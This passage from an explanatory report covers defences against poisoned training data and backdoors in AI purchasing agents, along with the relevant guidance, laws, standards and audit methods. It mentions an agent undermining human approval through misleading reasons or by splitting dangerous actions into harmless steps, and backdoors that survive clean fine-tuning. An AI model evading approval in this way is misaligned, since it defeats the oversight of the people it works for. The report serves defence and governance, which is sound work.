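Published research has paid more attention to keeping attacks out than to limiting the damage or recovering afterwards. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 247 are meant to prevent an attack, 141 to detect one and 48 to limit the damage. Only 14 repair a compromised system, and two support recovery after an incident. The sources link safeguards to particular attacks in 660 cases but report tests of only 278, and Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32.

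The agent should ask a person before taking actions that are hard to reverse. This works best if it asks rarely. Suppose the agent places 200 orders a day and an employee takes 30 seconds to check each one. That is 100 minutes of repetitive work, and the employee will probably start approving orders without reading them. If the agent asks only about new accounts, new delivery addresses and unusually large orders, there might be five requests a day, and the employee could spend several minutes on each.

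The request should show facts such as the account number, the amount, where each came from and how they differ from the last order. Ordinary software should produce this information from the labels and the register. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that an agent can undermine approval by giving a misleading reason or splitting a dangerous action into harmless-looking steps. The employee should therefore see the whole sequence, and the payment tool should accept only the exact account and amount the employee approved.

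## Laws, standards and audits of data

The pump manufacturer can limit its own agent's payments, but it can't inspect the web text its base model was trained on or the systems of the vendor that sold it demonstrations. For those, it depends on what the law requires of other companies and on the contract terms it can get. Few of the laws in force in October 2026 require anyone to look for planted data, and most of the specific guidance is voluntary.

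### The 2025 information sheet

In May 2025, the NSA issued a ten-step data security sheet, which it wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The sheet is not legally binding, but CISA's alert announcing it, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it.

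| Step | Advice | Use against planted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources and provenance | Prefer authoritative sources and log the data's path in a signed, append-only ledger | Helps trace bad data once someone has identified it |
| 2. Integrity | Check hashes in storage and transit | Reveals changes made after the hash |
| 3. Signatures | Sign originals and every revision, including human feedback and other post-training data | Shows whose key approved a change |
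| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Process data in isolated, protected environments | Makes tampering during processing harder |
| 5. Access | Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access | Reduces the number of people who can alter it |
| 6. Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and in use | Mainly protects secrecy |
| 7. Storage | Use certified storage devices | Mainly protects secrecy |
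| 8. Privacy techniques | Mask data, add noise or train without pooling it | Noise can limit a record's influence, but unpooled training may let in malicious participants |
| 9. Deletion | Erase drives before reuse or disposal | Almost none |
| 10. Risk assessment | Repeat it regularly | Depends on whether the assessor considers poisoning |

The steps mostly establish where data came from and who can access it. For examining the content, the sheet later recommends anomaly detection and filtering before every training run, and comparing several models' answers.

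Two of the sheet's later recommendations look weak against backdoors. The first is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, but later results from Souly and colleagues suggest that this may not stop a backdoor. The second is a rule of thumb that treats gradual changes in performance as probable drift (ordinary change in a system's input data over time) and abrupt ones as a probable attack. This rule could miss dormant backdoors and gradual memory attacks.

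### Certificates about known compromise

The NSA sheet advises buyers to strongly consider requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". This protection is weak because it covers only the compromised data a vendor knows about, and the vendor may know no more than the buyer, since people who plant data don't disclose it. A vendor unaware of 100 bad recordings in its files could sign the certificate honestly, and the manufacturer's agent could still leak account details.

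The certificate has some value because a vendor that had already discovered a break-in would have to disclose it or lie in writing, and the lie would give the buyer a legal claim. It would be more useful if the contract also required the vendor to report anything it learns later, since compromised data is often discovered only after the sale.

The sheet suggests that people who compile web datasets make a stronger promise, certifying to the best of their ability that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. Nobody can check this for billions of web pages, and the sheet itself describes filtering at that scale as a "best-effort endeavor". It also makes a better suggestion, that providers describe their filtering methods and supply test results. The manufacturer can then compare vendors' detection rates, which it couldn't do if each vendor only gave an assurance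 that nobody knows of a problem.

The sheet also recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid using it for now. The manufacturer can't realistically do this, because its base model was already trained on such data. It can only ask the model's developer for assurances and be cautious if it receives none.

### Later guidance on supply chains and agents

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries published further guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, in March 2026. It warns that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication. It recommends keeping external data on an isolated system until automated tests have checked it for poisoning and other malicious content. It also recommends a bill of materials for every AI system, a register of approved model versions, and contracts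 that include audit rights. A company that tests a model by comparing its results with a reference dataset has to protect that dataset too, because a poisoned reference makes the comparison meaningless.

The guidance is less convincing on repair. It lists fine-tuning, pruning and compression as ways to reduce some poisoning, but fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' agents almost intact. The guidance also reports that attackers are already poisoning training data, citing "joint reporting" that appears to be the 2025 sheet. That sheet describes the methods and their low cost but doesn't identify a victim, so it adds little evidence of real attacks.

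The March guidance mostly refers readers elsewhere for advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), co-authored with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers them directly. In one of its examples, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits the agent's permissions, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

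Its recommendations resemble the run-time controls in the previous section. Companies should allow only approved tools and versions, check what tools return, record which information the agent retrieved, and be able to return the agent to a known good state. The designers, not the agent, should decide when a person has to approve an action. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the manufacturer could let its agent compare catalogues, but probably not pay invoices.

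The document recommends that the language model consider how far to trust each data source when making decisions. This is too weak. Software outside the model should determine how far to trust each source, as with the labels on memories. The document also covers little about the recordings used to train agents. It recommends training in simulated environments but doesn't address who could have altered them.

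### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets different duties for general-purpose models and for systems it classifies as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The table includes two other binding laws for comparison.

| Rule | Who must act | Duty concerning data | Status in October 2026 |
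|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Technical documentation and a public summary of training content | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Adequate cybersecurity for the model | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Data governance, and measures against poisoning | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
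| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Public summary of training datasets | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Anyone handling personal data within its scope | Accuracy, and security against unauthorised processing | In force since 2018 |

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to account for the origin of their training, validation and test data and for how people labelled and cleaned it, and to examine it for bias and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A poisoned recording could meet most of these requirements if, for example, it showed every step of a relevant purchase from a typical supplier, including a malicious step.

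Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers poisoning. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires providers to adopt measures, "where appropriate", against attacks on training data and pre-trained components. The same sentence covers inputs designed to make a model err, which could plausibly include a malicious document that an agent retrieves. It doesn't mention agent memory, recorded trajectories or graders. The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* adds that solutions should suit the system's risks and context. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this article and the equivalent provision for general-purpose models.

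The later date applies to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, and the earlier one to uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so they won't move again automatically if the standards are late. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether retraining an agent on a new year's data would count as a significant change.

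Buying bearings isn't among the high-risk uses, so Articles 10 and 15 probably won't apply to the manufacturer's agent even in 2028. They would apply if the company also used the agent to rank job applicants. Another provision would then require the company to ensure that input data under its control is relevant and representative. This is the closest the postponed rules come to governing the data an agent reads at work, and it mainly addresses the quality of that data rather than attacks on it.

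The Omnibus also strengthened the rules on suppliers. Legal 500 reports that providers of high-risk systems will need written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components, and that a breach can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. It is unclear whether a set of demonstrations counts as a component, so a careful provider would sign agreements with its data vendors too.

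The duties on general-purpose models matter more to the manufacturer today because they apply to whoever built its base model. The public summary follows a Commission template and lists the main datasets and the top tenth of scraped domains by amount of content, but not individual pages. A poisoned comment on a small site could therefore be in the training data without its domain appearing in the summary. The technical documentation, which regulators can see but the public can't, has to describe where the data came from and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources.

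### US state laws

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level description of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The description must include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, when it collected them and whether it used synthetic data. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022.

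A dataset summary could help a buyer notice that two vendors depend on the same source, or that a developer used synthetic data without identifying the model that generated it. But the law doesn't require developers to test for poisoning or to link individual records to models, so a summary could be accurate even if the dataset were heavily poisoned.

SB 53, another California law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. This requirement covers an intruder who edits a finished model, but not a stranger whose web page influenced the weights through ordinary training.

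### Which standards reach agents

A standard can affect a company without being law, because customers ask for certificates and regulators may accept compliance as evidence. Most formal standards describe data as a collection that someone gathers, checks and then uses. That description suits a file of demonstrations better than a website that responds to an agent or a memory that the agent rewrites every day.

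| Document | What it is | Trajectories and feedback | Environments and graders | Memory and retrieved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Standards on data quality for machine learning | Only as ordinary datasets | No specific treatment | No specific treatment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI, with certification | Under general rules for data | No specific treatment | No specific treatment |
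| NIST AI 100-2 | Taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev and colleagues) | Poisoning of training data | Limited | Indirect prompt injection and agents |
| OWASP's AI security guide | Advice on threats and controls | Yes | Reward functions and plan libraries | Yes |
| OWASP's agentic top ten | List of risks | Mainly through supply chains | Limited | Memory and context poisoning |

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been developing a standard on dataset quality and governance, prEN 18284, to support Article 10 of the EU AI Act. It belongs with the ISO data standards in this comparison because Article 10 concerns training, validation and test datasets.

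OWASP goes furthest in calling for protection of an agent's other inputs, including system prompts (the standing instructions that shape its behaviour) and libraries of plans that it reuses. If a supplier altered the manufacturer's saved plan for urgent orders, the agent could skip the second quote without any change to its weights or memory. OWASP recommends checking such plans for tampering and checking each new plan against company policy before the agent carries it out, but nobody certifies compliance with this advice.

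The certificates that vendors hold may cover less. OWASP notes that ISO/IEC 42001 mentions the security of development data only briefly. ISO 27001, the general standard for information security, doesn't explicitly cover the development environment, though it can if the company adds training data and model weights to its list of protected assets. Advice to separate development from live systems also doesn't fully suit AI, because AI developers normally need the real data, while conventional software developers can test with fake data. A buyer should therefore read the scope statement on a vendor's certificate, because one that covers the vendor's payroll and email but not its recording servers would provide little assurance about the demonstrations.

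The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using the threat taxonomies from OWASP and the research organisation MITRE to plan defences, but warns that existing frameworks concentrate on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. Its reading list includes OWASP's newer agentic top ten, which should cover some of those attacks.

### What developers disclose

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have tended to describe training data by broad category. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists public web data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, and mentions filtering for quality and risk. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, gives a similar list, which includes data from labelling services and paid contractors and data that Anthropic generated.

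Neither card identifies the data vendors or reports what share of deliberately planted records the filters caught, but both report tests of prompt injection. A buyer could therefore learn more about how well a model resists a malicious web page during use than about how well the developer guards against the same page during training.

Anthropic's card also discloses that early versions of Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios in one of the company's own research papers, because transcripts from that research had accidentally entered the pretraining data. The disclosure shows that a developer can trace odd behaviour to particular documents and publish what it found. Similar reports about failed vendor checks or poisoned data found before training would give buyers more concrete information than a list of categories.

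### What an audit could examine

An audit should check both that the company has written down its controls and that they work. For the manufacturer's demonstration vendor, four tests would cover most of the process.

The auditor could first choose 60 of the 4,000 recordings at random and ask for each one's full history, including the saved web pages, the teacher model's version, later edits and every dataset that used it. The auditor has to choose them because a vendor would tend to pick its best records. If all 60 histories are complete, the share of incomplete ones in the whole set is probably below 5% (3 ÷ 60). The auditor should also start from a few known web pages and search forward to the recordings that used them, because tracing back from a recording may not reveal a missing link.

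In the second test, which covers signatures, the auditor recomputes the hashes of the files that the training job actually loaded, compares them with the signed list, and checks that each signer had authority when they signed. The NSA sheet advises aborting a training run when the database fails its certificate check. To test this, the auditor can change one record in a test copy of the database and try to start a run.

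A third test measures screening. The auditor plants 50 harmless test recordings through the same route as ordinary deliveries, without telling the people who run the screen. One might show an agent sending an invented address to a server the auditor controls. If the screen flags 45, the best estimate of its true positive rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The recordings need varied wording and different kinds of fault, because a screen may recognise one template and miss everything else. The auditor also needs a list of the planted recordings and proof that staff removed every one before training.

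The last test is a restore drill. The auditor announces an imaginary discovery, for example that a supplier's website was malicious during the first week of March. Staff then have to find the affected recordings and models, restore a clean checkpoint, remove memories that came from the site, and identify orders that relied on them. The auditor records how long this takes and what they miss. Staff may discover during the drill, rather than during a real attack, that nobody saved the model before fine-tuning.

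All four tests can succeed while a backdoor remains. An attacker may have used a method unlike any in the planted recordings, and a page with a complete and accurate history can still be malicious. An audit report should therefore give the number and type of tests and the failures, and should not declare the data clean.

### The case for and against outside access

Companies can run these tests themselves, but buyers have little reason to accept the results without an independent check. A vendor loses sales if it reports a poor detection rate, and its staff may design test records they expect the screen to catch. Access for outside testers is especially valuable for base models, because one undetected backdoor could affect every company that builds on the model.

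Developers have reasonable objections to giving auditors a whole dataset. Their choice of data is commercially valuable, recordings may contain customers' names, prices and account numbers, and thieves could steal the auditor's copy. A sampled audit needs much less data. The auditor can examine 60 recordings on the vendor's own computers, with personal details masked, and take away only the results.

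Disclosure could also help attackers get past the filter. Knowing how a filter works helped attackers evade some of the detectors described earlier, but not the published web filters. An auditor can avoid most of the risk by publishing detection rates and keeping the filter's rules and the test records private.

Cost is a weaker objection to auditing small datasets than large ones. Checking 60 histories at half an hour each takes 30 hours. Checking a base model's pipeline would take far longer, but one audit could serve all the model's customers. Someone would still have to pay for it, and an auditor whose income depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient. Regulators could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor or repeating part of the work.

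Access now depends largely on bargaining power. The EU's AI Office has inspection powers, and Legal 500 reports that the office's exclusive responsibility covers systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider, with some exceptions. Elsewhere, a buyer may have only its contract to rely on. NCSC-NZ recommends including audit rights in it. The manufacturer might well get these rights from a small demonstration vendor that needs the sale, but is unlikely to get them from the developer of its base model, whose data it is least able to check.
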